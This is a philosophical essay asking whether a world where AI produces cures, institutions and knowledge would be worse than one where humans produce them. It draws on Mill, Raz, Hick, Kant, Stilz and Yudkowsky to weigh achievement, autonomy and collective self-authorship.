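Perfectionists can also say that our capacities have built-in aims. The aim of reasoning about the world is to know it, and the aim of practical reasoning is to attain one's ends, so someone who fails has not fully succeeded in exercising the capacity. Von Kriegstein objects that reaching an aim does not show that one pursued it better. Bradford's version in *Failure* partly avoids this objection because she treats reaching the aim as a further good rather than as a better exercise of the capacity. But she then relies on two basic goods, where perfectionism seemed to offer one. If she adds success because it seems valuable, she has not explained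 why it is valuable.

Von Kriegstein argues that perfectionists must defend their basic principle directly and cannot rely on the attractive list of goods it is supposed to produce. He does not claim to have refuted perfectionism.

Von Kriegstein's objection affects how we compare the two worlds. Knowledge is one of the matched goods, so people in both worlds understand the same theorems. But a strict perfectionist values the reasoning, and people who work out a proof themselves probably reason more than people who study an AI's proof. For that perfectionist, the AI-made world could be worse even though its people know just as much. If knowledge is good in itself, as his objection suggests, people who learn from the AI have that good in full, however little work it took.

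### Achievements that nobody needs

In a thought experiment that Dunkle describes, Bradford imagines a utopia rather like the AI-made world, where everything people could need is readily available and a pill cures boredom. She expects that people would still find ways to challenge themselves. They would not need the challenges for anything, so she concludes that difficult activities are worth choosing for their own sake.

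The utopia is weak evidence, since people might seek challenges there out of habit, as Crisp's account of accomplishment would suggest. Hobbies are somewhat better evidence, because people actually do bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy something better. This does not prove that the effort is good for them, but it makes the idea less strange.

If Bradford is right, an achievement can be valuable even if nobody needed the result. Someone in the AI-made world could spend twenty years on a problem that an AI solved long ago, without looking up the answer, and exercise will and reason as fully as the person who would have solved it first. The rival accounts don't require that anyone need the result either. Dunkle considers how hard other people would find the task, while von Kriegstein considers how hard the achiever finds it and how likely an average adult would be to fail. Hirji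 thinks that a poet has to write good poems to realize her talent, but not that the world has to need more of them.

This makes achievement a weaker objection to the AI-made world than it first seems. The value of achievement gives people a reason to do difficult things, but it doesn't require those things to include curing diseases or running institutions.

This might be a sign that the theory has left something out, as Bradford's own discussion of laundry suggests. Her account implies that washing clothes with a washboard is an achievement, because it is difficult. She explains that people should not bother, because they have obligations and more valuable achievements to pursue. But in the AI-made world, AI has taken over many of the tasks that now seem more important, so her reasons for not bothering are weaker, and a life devoted to washing clothes by hand begins to look quite good. Anyone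 who finds that hard to believe probably thinks that it matters what effort is for.

Someone who thinks so could borrow an idea that Bradford applies to evil achievements. As von Kriegstein explains in his review, she holds that when someone pursues an evil end and attains it, the combination of pursuit and product is bad, in addition to the badness of the product. They could likewise claim that when people set out to protect children and succeed, the combination is good, in addition to the value of their effort and of the children's protection. The AI-made world would lack this good, and difficult hobbies could not replace it. But Bradford's account of will and reason does not explain why meeting a real need should have this extra value, since people can exercise both just as fully on a problem nobody needs solved.

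## Directing one's own life and being free to fail

An AI could supply people with achievements as well as vaccines. Suppose Ben lives in the AI-made world and has an AI adviser that knows him thoroughly. It tells him which twenty-year problem will stretch his abilities, where to live while he works on it and whom to marry. The advice is always good, and Ben always follows it. He works as hard and as competently as Bradford requires, so his life contains plenty of achievement. But it may lack self-authorship, which means shaping one's life through one's own choices and actions.

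### Choosing a plan of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill calls the free development of individuality one of the leading essentials of wellbeing, and complains that most people don't value it for its own sake. He writes that someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, gather what he needs for the decision, make it, and keep to it firmly. Mill grants that a person might stay on a good path without doing any of this, but asks what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being".

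He gives three reasons not to follow custom blindly. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. A custom may suit most people but not you. And even a good custom that suits you won't improve your judgment if you follow it only because it is the custom, since mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Ben's adviser has read the evidence correctly and knows what suits him, so only the third reason counts against following its advice.

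That point has little force if judgment matters only as a way of choosing well, because Ben has a better way. Mill has to hold that exercising judgment is itself part of living well, much as Bradford holds that exercising will and reason is. But Mill wants people to use their judgment to decide how to live, while Bradford's climber can exercise his will and reason on a mountain that someone else picked for him.

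He thinks it would be absurd for adults to ignore what others have learned, but he wants them to interpret it in their own way. Ben can therefore consult his adviser, argue with it and often follow its advice while remaining the author of his life, as long as he still asks whether the advice is right for him.

In the same chapter Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be "a considerable loss" to replace even the people of his own day with them, though he considers those people starved specimens of what human beings could become. This is not a judgment on the AI-made world, which still has its people, because in Mill's example the machines replace the people themselves. His point is that human beings matter more than the work they produce. Whether they lose anything when machines do the work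 depends on whether they go on developing. Mill praised leisure when arguing against Carlyle, so he would not have minded machines growing the corn. He might have minded them trying court cases, since judging a case requires the powers he wanted people to use.

A person can also make all his own choices and still fall short of Mill's ideal. For Mill, a person has a character only if his desires are his own and express his nature as he has developed it; otherwise he has no more character than a steam engine. Mill worried about people who never asked themselves what they would like, because it did not occur to them to want anything but what was customary. Ben's desires would not be his own either if an adviser quietly taught him to want whatever it was about to recommend. He would get everything he wanted, so a simple desire theory could not explain what had gone wrong.

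### Part author of a life

Mill said that a person's own way of laying out his life is the best because it is his own. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, quotes this and prefers the more modest claim that the value of autonomy is "adverbial". Most people who live autonomously aim at friendship, music or medicine rather than at autonomy itself, and their autonomy lies in how they pursue these things.

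The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential recent account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, quotes its central statement: "An autonomous person is part author of his own life." Raz adds that whether a life is autonomous depends on how it came about and what it might have been, as well as on what it contains. Two people could have the same career, marriage and friends, yet only one of them might have an autonomous life. Comparing them is like comparing the two worlds, but with individual lives.

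Raz distinguishes living autonomously from having the ability to do so, and thinks the ability is valuable only because living autonomously is valuable. As Burra explains, the ability depends on mental capacities such as planning, on an adequate range of options, and on independence from coercion and manipulation.

To show what an adequate range of options means, Raz describes a man in a pit who has only trivial choices, and a hounded woman who can think only about staying alive. Neither is autonomous. People in the AI-made world are much safer than the woman, and unlike the man, they can make choices with lasting consequences, such as whom to marry or which faith to follow. Raz also wants options varied enough for people to use all the capacities they have an innate drive to use, and the AI-made world could provide that too.

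Some options, however, depend on what other people do. Raz observes that someone who regularly designs buildings is an architect only if their society recognizes the profession. Likewise, a person in the AI-made world could study a virus for twenty years without being a medical researcher in the full sense, if nobody relies on her for medicine. This helps explain why a difficult hobby might not replace a profession even when it takes as much will and reason. But losing the profession does not show that her life lacks autonomy, because Raz requires only an adequate range of options, and many professions have disappeared without making people less autonomous.

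Independence concerns why a person has the options she has. Two people may face the same choices, one because of natural conditions and the other because somebody deliberately interfered. Raz holds that deliberate interference always invades autonomy, while natural conditions need not. So if AI systems banned human research, they would invade Ben's autonomy in a way that they do not by merely finishing the research before him, even if he did the same thing afterwards in both cases.

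The philosopher David Enoch thinks that, other things being equal, an autonomous life is better because it is autonomous. He separates two values within autonomy. Nonalienation is roughly a fit between a person's life and what she deeply cares about, and sovereignty is roughly having the final say. Ben's adviser can give him a life that fits him perfectly. Ben also has as much sovereignty as he wants to use, but he wants to use very little.

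Raz is more cautious. He thinks autonomy matters so much to us because nobody in our societies can prosper without it, and that may not be true of the AI-made world. He also thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. On this view, the freedom to be cruel to animals has no value, so people lose nothing that matters when they lose it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this second claim, from *The Morality of Freedom*, too strong. One reason to agree is that a cashier who stays honest through years of chances to steal seems more the author of her honesty than a cashier who never had a chance.

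### Living by someone else's design

Other people can also make important decisions about a life before it begins. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, Habermas considers parents who choose their child's genes, perhaps to give her a talent for mathematics or music. Defenders compare this to hiring a tutor, and argue that if parents may shape a child through her education, they may also shape her through her genes.

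Habermas answers that upbringing works through communication. Even domineering parents have reasons, which the child can later examine and reject, but a genetically designed child cannot reject her genome in this way. If she dislikes what her parents intended, she may be unable to see herself as the "undivided author" of her own life. Habermas is troubled that her genes reflect another person's intention, even though she need not have fewer options than anyone else, since nobody chooses their own genes. He is also troubled that she can never design her designer, because he thinks relationships between equals must in principle be reversible.

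He makes an exception for preventing extreme evils, because we can assume the child would consent. He also has doubts about his own argument. A child who takes up the intended talent as her own ambition would not necessarily feel alienated. People who learned that somebody had selected their genes might shrug and say "so what?", much as people got used to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin.

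The vaccine falls under the exception no matter who designs it, since almost anyone would consent to protection from a disease that kills children. Institutions are closer to the disputed cases. By Habermas's standard, much depends on whether people can question and change their design. A constitution drafted by an AI resembles a genome if nobody can alter it, but it is more like an upbringing if the AI explains it and will amend it on request.

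Still, even in the human-made world, nearly everyone lives with institutions, cures and works of art that somebody else produced, often centuries earlier. In either world, a person who produces none of these can decide whom to love and what to believe. If AI leaves such decisions to individuals, most people can direct their own lives as fully in the AI-made world as in the human-made one. The exceptions are people like Ben, who planned their lives around doing what AI now does.

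### Goodness that could have failed

Theologians have long asked why a powerful and benevolent being would leave anything important to people when it could bring about good results directly. This question is part of theodicy, the attempt to justify God's goodness given that evil exists.

Hick (1963), in *The Problem of Evil*, argues that the world is meant for "soul-making", in which free people develop by facing real difficulties, rather than for comfort. Sceptics, he says, picture God as a man building a cage for a pet, who naturally makes it as pleasant as he can. Hick supports his view by imagining a world without pain. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, a robbed bank would fill up again, and a falling climber would float to the ground. Nobody would have to work or look after anyone else. Nature would constantly adjust to prevent harm, so it would have no fixed laws for science to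 study. Courage would have no point without danger, and people could not form the idea of generosity.

In the AI-made world, by contrast, natural laws still hold, climbers can fall, and people can betray and comfort one another. That world has removed many of the needs that call for courage and generosity, but far from all. If Hick is right, people there have fewer occasions for some virtues, which is a much smaller loss than the one he describes.

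Nobody would need those occasions if God had created people with the virtues already in place. Ratio Christi's *Is Evil Necessary for Soul-Making?* quotes Hick's reply that goodness people build up through their own choices over time is more valuable than goodness they have not earned. Earp, in *God and the problem of evil*, points out that Hick himself admits this is a value judgement. Not everybody shares it. Given two equally patient nurses, one patient by temperament and the other after years of mastering her anger, some people admire the nurse who struggled, while others think patience is most perfect when it comes easily. Philosophers disagree in much the same way about Heifetz's effortless playing.

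Hick also concedes that hardship often fails to improve people and can leave them resentful, frightened and selfish. He concludes that soul-making must continue after death to have more than partial success, and that only a very great future good could justify all the suffering along the way. Anyone who uses his argument to defend human struggle without sharing his belief in an afterlife cannot appeal to that future good.

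The philosopher Richard Swinburne puts more weight on responsibility. He thinks it is good for people to be of use and to matter to one another, and that God gives them this good by making them able to hurt as well as help. He compares a God who allowed only trivial harms to a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger but watches every move and steps in at the first mistake. On this view, the vaccine researchers have received something valuable, because children's lives depend on them.

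The difficulty is that the children would suffer so that researchers could carry the responsibility. Swinburne replies that God, as the source of everyone's existence, has rights over people that they do not have over each other. But no laboratory or government has such rights, so even if he is correct, nobody could justify withholding the AI's vaccine for this purpose.

J. L. Mackie denied that free people must sometimes go wrong. In a 1955 article that Hick quotes, he argued that if there is no contradiction in a person freely choosing the good on one occasion, there is none in their freely choosing it on every occasion. He concluded that an all-powerful God could have made people who were free and always acted rightly, and that a wholly good God would have done so.

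Hick replies that such people would not be free in relation to God. A patient who acts out a hypnotist's suggestions feels free, but the hypnotist has already decided what the patient will do. God would be in the same position if he made people who had to choose well. Habermas makes a similar complaint about designed children. In both cases, the problem is that someone else's will has shaped the person's own. Neither complaint applies to someone who happens to choose well all her life. She could have failed, and nothing suggests that her goodness would be worth more if she had.

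Madden and Hare object that Hick treats freedom as all or nothing. They argue that God could have given people partial freedom, letting them commit some wrongs but not the most terrible ones.

### The God Machine and Little Alex

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu imagined a machine that would give people roughly this kind of partial freedom. Their God Machine knows everything and changes a person's mind only when that person is about to do something seriously immoral. The example comes from a debate about moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve people's motives and conduct.

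John Harris objects that enhancements which work on people's emotions and motives, and not on their understanding, would take away the "freedom to fall". The phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man able to stand but free to fall. Pugh's *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* reconstructs the exchange that followed, which concerns an imagined machine that intervenes only when someone would choose to do serious wrong. Persson and Savulescu argue that people who never choose to do serious wrong remain responsible for what they do, since the machine never interferes with them. On Pugh's reading, Harris replies that responsibility requires our decisions to make a real difference to what happens, and that while the machine is running, nobody gets murdered whatever anyone decides.

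Suppose, in a variation on the vaccine case, that an AI could design the vaccine but will step in only if human researchers fail. They succeed, and the AI does nothing. Persson and Savulescu's reasoning implies that the researchers are as responsible for the vaccine as they would have been without the AI. Harris's reasoning implies that they are less responsible, because the children would have had a vaccine anyway. Persson and Savulescu seem right about who made the vaccine, since the researchers did all the work, just as a lifeguard who pulls out a swimmer has rescued him even if a colleague was standing ready. But Harris seems right that less depended on the researchers, which means they had less of what Swinburne values. An AI that only stands by could therefore leave people's achievements intact and still reduce their responsibility.

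Pugh doubts that Harris can explain why the freedom to fall should outweigh the good conduct that would come from losing it. We ought to stop a murderer even though this restricts his freedom to act. Harris could say that the God Machine is worse than a policeman because it changes the murderer's mind instead of just physically restraining him. But Harris thinks we cannot separate the value of choosing from the value of acting, and describes decisions that lead to no action as "morally and practically barren".

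The distinction between choosing and acting matters in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, where Alex, a violent young man, undergoes aversion therapy that makes him sick whenever he begins to form a violent intention. Most commentators think the treatment destroys his freedom of choice. Pugh disagrees, because Alex can still decide to hurt someone but cannot act on that decision. A different treatment could alter his feelings so that he never decided on violence.

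Michael Hauskeller's "Little Alex" problem is based on Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, who is conditioned to feel sick at the thought of violence. Alex does less harm after the treatment, yet something seems to have gone wrong. Hauskeller takes this to show that moral freedom, the freedom to choose between good and evil, is a great good that moral enhancement would undermine.

Alex's case may be a poor guide, though. The treatment leaves him sick, helpless and no kinder than before, and any of these could explain why it disturbs us. We might be less disturbed if it had made him gentle. Most people could not bring themselves to stab a stranger, and we don't usually think this inability deprives them of a great good.

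### Freedom as a catalyst

Danaher (2018), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, rejects Hauskeller's argument because he sees reasons to think that moral enhancement does not undermine moral freedom, and because he doubts that moral freedom is good in itself. He thinks moral freedom is more likely to be an axiological catalyst, which has no value of its own but makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse.

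Comparing deeds that have the same results shows the appeal of this idea. A stranger who freely gives you a kidney does something better than one who donates on a hypnotist's orders, even though you recover equally well. Likewise, a man who freely kills his neighbour does something worse than one who kills while sleepwalking. If freedom were simply good, the free killing would be better in one respect than the sleepwalker's, which is hard to believe.

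A defender of Hauskeller could insist that the free killing does have something in its favour, but that its extra wickedness outweighs this. To decide between the two views, we need a case where someone is free but does nothing good or bad. An example might be choosing which of two identical tins of soup to open, where freedom seems to be worth nothing. The man in the pit has plenty of this kind of freedom, and it seems worthless there too. This favours Danaher, but not decisively, because his opponent can reply that only freedom over important matters is valuable, and that important choices are rarely neutral.

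Raz and Mill had similar ideas before him. Raz thought that someone who autonomously chooses the bad has a worse life than someone who lives a comparable life without autonomy. Mill wrote that people with strong desires are capable "perhaps of more evil, but certainly of more good". His claim is more optimistic than the catalyst view, since a catalyst does not favour good deeds over bad ones.

If people in the human-made world freely did all the good that AI did in the AI-made world, the catalyst makes the human-made world better. But people rarely make history through good deeds alone. Suppose the human-made world reached its fair institutions through slavery and conquest, as many real societies did. Those wrongs are then worse than the same suffering would have been if nobody had chosen to inflict it, and the AI-made world may be better overall.

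Danaher's view also seems to imply that a disaster is less bad when AI causes it. Suppose a defective vaccine kills ten thousand people. In one case, an executive knew about the defect and sold the vaccine anyway. In another, an AI designed the vaccine and nobody could have foreseen the defect. If the AI has no moral freedom, Danaher's view implies that the first case is worse.

This implication is less shocking than it sounds, because many people already think that a massacre is worse than a landslide that kills the same number, while agreeing that the victims lose just as much in both. It is also quite narrow. If human researchers had caused the defect through an honest mistake, their disaster would be about as bad as the AI's, because they would have done nothing wicked for freedom to make worse. People also often share the blame for what a machine does. If a company released the AI after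 ignoring warnings about it, the company chose freely, and that freedom makes its choice worse.

The claim that freedom makes a large difference is harder to accept. Suppose we could prevent either a massacre of a thousand people or a landslide that would kill a thousand and one, but not both. Anyone who would prevent the landslide because it is the worse outcome must think that the killers' freedom adds less badness than a single extra death. If freedom adds equally little to good deeds, having human researchers find the vaccine themselves cannot be worth even one child's life. Someone who wants to give human effort more weight could claim that freedom improves good deeds much more than it worsens bad ones, but the kidney and sleepwalker cases give no reason to think so.

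These comparisons change if the AI has moral freedom of its own. Its crimes would then be as bad as human crimes and its good deeds as good as human ones, so the AI-made world would be full of freely chosen good deeds. Anyone who still thought that world worse would have to explain why it matters that humans did not do them.

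## Humanity as the author of its own history

One explanation is that a civilization's history should be its own work. A people, or humanity as a whole, has collective self-authorship when it shapes its own institutions and history. Those who value this think it adds value to a world beyond what each member achieves.

Suppose everyone in the AI-made world has a difficult project of the kind Bradford recommends and directs their own life. Ben studies his virus, his neighbour restores old boats, and both chose their own work, spouses and religions. Individually, these people may lack very little. But nothing they do affects their civilization's direction. Its laws, medicine and physics would be the same without them. Someone who still finds this world lacking must think that people should shape their shared history as well as their own lives.

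### Kant's third proposition

Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) sets out nine propositions about the course of history. The third is that nature wanted human beings to have no happiness or perfection except what they created through their own reason. Kant says nature gave them only hands, without a bull's horns or a lion's claws. They had to work out their own food, shelter, amusements and knowledge, and even become good-hearted by their own efforts, so that if they ever reached happiness they alone would deserve the credit. He writes that it is as if nature "aimed more at his rational self-esteem than at his well-being".

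Few people now believe that nature has aims, and it isn't clear how literally Kant meant this. Guyer (2012), in *Nature, Freedom, and Happiness*, remarks that the essay's introduction never clearly states why Kant puts these propositions forward. If we set aside nature's purpose, a judgment about value remains. Kant thinks being worthy of happiness matters as well as being happy, and that human beings become worthy through their own actions.

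Kant is thinking here of the species, because reason takes many generations to develop. He found it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last will have the good fortune to live in. The last generation has not earned its happiness in the ordinary sense, since its ancestors did most of the work. People in the AI-made world also benefit from work they did not do. Kant's view counts against their world only if people can share in the credit for what their ancestors did but not for what an AI did (leaving aside any credit humans deserve for building the AI).

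Kant thought that people abuse their freedom and so need a master who will make them obey just laws. But the master has to be human, so he will abuse his freedom too and need a master of his own. Kant called this the hardest problem of all and concluded that nobody could ever solve it completely, because humans are made of "crooked wood". An AI is not human, so a benevolent one might be the just master he thought impossible. Yet Kant also said that humankind must achieve a just constitution by itself, like all its other goals, so he would apparently have to reject the only complete solution. His only stated reason is that nature demands it, and anyone who wants to keep his conclusion today needs a different reason.

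### What a perfect ruler would make of people

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill attacks the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. For the sake of argument, he grants that the despot passes good laws, appoints the best people and administers justice well. He points out that this concedes a lot, since such a ruler would have to be all-seeing and follow every branch of government in every district, with only twenty-four hours in the day. Mill could hardly imagine anyone doing this, but a capable AI might be able to.

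Mill then asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He answers that they would be passive. Most people will not think hard about a question when doing so can have no practical effect, so they would know public affairs only as people know a craft whose tools they have never handled. They would also stop caring about their country once they had nothing to do for it, and turn to comfort and amusement. Mill therefore thinks that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. He blames the mild rule of Augustus for leaving the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. Later in the chapter, *That the Ideally Best Form of Government Is Representative Government*, he says that the issue depends on whether humanity is better off with an active type of character, which struggles against evils, or a passive type, which endures them.

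Much of this is a prediction, and it conflicts with Bradford's. She expects people whose needs are all met to go on challenging themselves. Mill thinks only a few people in each generation will exert their minds without a practical use in view. If he is right, difficult hobbies will not replace much of what people lose when AI takes over the work that matters.

Even so, his complaint is about what happens to individuals. If people under AI government stayed curious, energetic and public-spirited, perhaps because the AI took care to keep them so, Mill would have much less to object to. But he doubts that such people would put up with that kind of government. He says that any education that makes human beings "other than machines" eventually makes them claim control of their own actions. People in the AI-made world know as much as people in the human-made world, so Mill would expect them to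 ask for their government back. If they did, even a desire theorist could say they had lost something.

Mill also considers a despot who keeps absolute power in reserve but allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Political life could then grow, and many of the evils of despotism would disappear. But sooner or later most people would oppose something the despot wanted. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot, and if he did not, the people would learn that they had been free only because he allowed it. Similarly, if an AI leaves parliaments and courts to humans, who governs depends on whose decision prevails when the humans and the AI disagree.

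### Makers and takers

Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, limited this argument about good despotism to countries "at all advanced in civilisation". Many people under colonial rule wanted to govern themselves regardless of how civilized Europeans considered them. Kwame Nkrumah, who led the Gold Coast to independence as Ghana, said in 1953, "We prefer self-government with danger, to servitude in tranquility." He expected his people to make mistakes, as every other nation had. The Filipino leader Manuel Quezon went further, saying he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans.

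These statements are evidence that people can want self-rule even if it means worse government. But they do not show whether self-rule matters apart from good government, because colonial government was seldom close to ideal, Nkrumah was comparing dangerous self-rule with servitude, and both men stood to hold power after independence. To test that, we need the case of a well-governed colony.

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, argues that if decolonization was morally required only because colonial governments violated human rights, the subjects of a reformed colonial government that respected those rights would have no claim to independence. She thinks most people will reject that conclusion. The subjects might have a claim only because they lack the vote, so she supposes that in 2011 France had overthrown the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi, annexed the country and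 given Libyans the same rights as other French citizens, including the vote. Each Libyan would have more political power than before, yet it still seems that Libyans could reasonably want their own country back.

Her explanation is that people are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. A state exists because millions of people obey its laws, pay its taxes and cooperate with its officials, each expecting the others to do the same. When they do so willingly, the state is something they have created together, and it has a value for them that an equally just replacement would lack. Not everyone feels this attachment. Albert Einstein reportedly compared allegiance to a government to one's relationship with a life insurance company. A person with that attitude would not object to a competent foreign government or, presumably, to a competent AI.

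Ypi argues instead, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, that colonizers wrong the colonized by forcing them into a political association without equal and reciprocal terms. Suppose your parents arrange a marriage for you to a man who drinks and rules the household harshly. Later they admit their mistake, end the marriage and force you to marry someone richer, more handsome and better regarded. The second husband is better, but you again had no say in whom you married. Similarly, a colonial government can be better than the one it replaced and still wrong the people it rules.

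It is not obvious who suffers this wrong. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (van Wietmarschen 2018) reports Laura Valentini's argument that Ypi's account fails because it is ambiguous. In comparing the two worlds, it matters whether the victim is the people as a body or each of its members. If the victims are individuals, self-government may simply be one more thing that makes their lives go well. We would have a value that a welfarist could not accept only if a people can lose something that none of its members loses.

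In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz hold that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals, so a loss to the group matters morally only if individuals lose something of value. A moon landing, for example, may raise the world's admiration for the United States without making any American better off. They also consider an argument that self-government is good in itself. According to this argument, belonging to a people is an important part of who someone is, people need to express this in public, and politics is an essential part of public life, so the group needs its own government. Margalit and Raz accept the early steps but deny the conclusion, because people can express their membership politically in a state they share with other groups. They think a group needs its own government only when this helps it to prosper,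 for instance by protecting it from persecution or neglect.

But Margalit and Raz's alternative is a multinational state, where members of every group can still take part in politics. They think this opportunity is valuable in itself, even for those who never use it. People in the AI-made world don't have it, or have it in name only. So these critics of national self-government still give us a reason to regret the absence of human self-government, though the loss is to individuals.

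In *Critical Inquiry of Anna Stilz's Account of Decolonization*, Chan makes two objections to the idea that affirming one's institutions is good in itself. The first is that it would make immoral acts intrinsically valuable if people affirmed them. Stilz can answer this because she counts affirmation only when institutions protect basic rights. Affirmation might then work like Danaher's catalyst, making decent institutions better without redeeming wicked ones. Chan also objects that people may be confusing the value of governing themselves with the value of what self-government brings. This objection is harder to answer using colonial cases, because self-government nearly always brings other benefits, such as security against a ruler who might turn cruel.

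### The extra lion

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to remove those other benefits in his 2008 essay "Amputation of Destiny". He starts with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children travel to Narnia and help overthrow the White Witch, but the lion Aslan musters the army and defeats her. Yudkowsky complains that the children have little effect on the outcome, and that the plot would make more sense without Aslan.

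He finds the same flaw in the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health, while superintelligent AIs called Minds run their ships and cities. The people justify their comfortable lives by pointing to the help the Culture gives other civilizations. But the Minds could give this help better and faster on their own, so the humans who take part are filling roles invented for them.

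Yudkowsky then asks whether you would want Minds around if you could have the same health, wealth and technology without them. He would prefer humans to "stay on as the main characters", and he describes bringing in superintelligent persons above them as amputating someone else's destiny. He doesn't object to great intelligence itself, and would like people to grow into Minds at whatever pace is good for them. He also accepts that people created later might have emotions that let them live happily in the shadow of something greater.

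It is unclear whether Yudkowsky objects to someone else having the main part or to humans not having it. He suggests that the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no conscious experience. Such an AI could cure every disease and write every law without becoming a character in the story. Similarly, if the trouble with Aslan is that he outshines the children, replacing him with an enchanted catapult would solve it, but the children would be just as idle while the catapult did the fighting. Yudkowsky seems to object to idleness too, since he complains that the Culture's people ask a Mind for what they want when they could work out how to get it. That objection applies to the AI-made world whether or not the AI is conscious, while the objection to being outshone may apply only if it is.

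In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was only stating his intuitions, which many readers did not share, and said he should argue for them and engage with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky replied that he had described the problem and offered Narnia as a starker example. He did not know what else would count as an argument about what people value for its own sake.

Hanson's objection cannot be decisive, because every theory of final value relies on such judgments at some point. Hedonists, for example, rely on one when they claim that only pleasure is good. But an intuition counts for less when thoughtful people lack it. One reader did not care who the main characters were as long as the story continued, and another asked to be sent to the Culture. The Narnia example may also mislead us, because an event can spoil a story without making the characters' lives worse.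 If the Witch died of an illness in the first chapter, the Narnians would be better off, even though the book would be terrible.

Yudkowsky's question is still useful because it shows that some people have a preference even when health and wealth are held fixed. To judge whether that preference is reasonable, we have to ask what it would mean for billions of people to be the main character, and whether humanity ever was one.

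### Can humanity act?

An author has to be able to act, and Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups can act as groups, beyond what their members do individually. Such a group has goals and acts on its beliefs about its circumstances to reach them. This takes organization, because adding up members' opinions can produce inconsistent conclusions. Among three judges, one majority can agree that a contract forbade something and a different majority that the defendant did it, while a third majority finds him not liable because only one judge accepts both points. Courts and companies have procedures for keeping their views consistent.

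Humanity has no procedures of this kind, and it has never adopted a goal or changed its mind. Stilz relies on a less demanding account by the philosopher Christopher Kutz. He holds that people act together when they are aware of one another's intentions and each does their part because they see themselves as doing something jointly. Citizens of a modern state might meet these conditions. But a farmer in medieval Poland and one in medieval Peru were not acting together, since neither knew that the other's continent existed.

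Large parts of humanity sometimes act together. In 1967 the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign to eradicate smallpox. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War, and vaccinators in dozens of countries went from village to village, knowing that others were doing the same elsewhere. In 1980 the organization declared the disease eradicated. If an AI had eradicated smallpox, this joint action would not have happened, and no vaccinator would have had a share in it, which is different from a private achievement of equal difficulty. Still, this was the work of a campaign supported by many governments rather than of humanity as a whole, and most people did no more than get vaccinated.

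To say that humanity wrote its history is a metaphor. But states, movements, professions and research communities can be joint authors of what they do, and a world can contain more or less of this joint authorship even if its history as a whole has no single author.

### History without a plan

A further problem is that even these smaller groups seldom produce what they intend. Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The first person to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not know he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson distrusted stories about great founders such as Romulus and Lycurgus. He thought people like to match every work with an author, and so credit a lawgiver's plan with what grew out of a nation's circumstances.

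Kant agreed that individuals and peoples pursue their own purposes, often against one another, and he thought that their rivalry, vanity and greed push them to develop their abilities. Earlier generations did not intend what they built for later ones. Kant therefore credited humanity with work that, by his own account, nobody meant to do, and he had to attribute the plan to nature.

Collective self-authorship looks very hard to defend if humans arrived at their good institutions by accident. Charlie achieved nothing when a passing bird caused his golf ball to reach the hole, and a species that developed fair courts by accident might deserve no more credit. If authorship requires a plan, a civilization that an AI deliberately designed would even be the first with an authored history.

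But people can make something together without planning it. Nobody designed the English language, yet its speakers made it by choosing words that suited them and copying one another. Ferguson himself says that institutions result from human action. In the AI-made world, the laws and the medicine would not result from human design or, for the most part, from human action.

Ferguson also exaggerated. He wrote that "No constitution is formed by concert", but twenty years after his book appeared, delegates met in Philadelphia and argued over a constitution clause by clause. He was partly right even about them, because they borrowed from English practice and could not foresee much of what would follow. Yet later generations could see what followed and change it. Opponents of slavery, for example, set out to abolish it in law and succeeded.

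Authorship comes in degrees. A people has more of it when its members understand what their institutions do, can change them, and sometimes change them on purpose. Chance discoveries and unexamined customs add little. By this standard, people have had much less authorship of real history than patriotic books suggest, but still a good deal. The people of the human-made world, who managed to build fair institutions, could have more if they knew roughly what they were doing.

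### People who never had a say

Most people in history had little influence on its course. A peasant woman in the year 1200 could not vote, hold office or attend a university, and she had about as much say over the direction of civilization as someone in the AI-made world. It is fair to ask what people like her would lose in that world.

One answer is that civilization depended on the farmer who grew food for the nearest town and taught her children a language and a trade, even though she did not direct it. Stilz makes a similar point about citizens who take no interest in politics, comparing them to herself as a member of her university. She skips the college-wide meetings and could not name all the deans, but she does her part willingly and would be upset if the university merged with another, even if her own job stayed the same.

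That comparison works for people who cooperate willingly, but not for an enslaved labourer who hauled stones for a temple. He contributed more than most free people did, but only because someone forced him to, and it would be grotesque to console him by calling him one of its authors. If we count only willing contributions, any loss of human authorship is smaller than it looks, and people who were excluded or coerced would have been far better off with an AI that treated them decently.

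Many people have been shut out of shaping history, but this does not show that authorship is worthless. When women campaigned for the vote, they wanted the power that men already had, and many of them would not have settled for kinder laws made by men. Being denied a share in running things can make people value it more. Everyone could have such a share in the human-made world, since its institutions are fair, but nobody could in the AI-made world.

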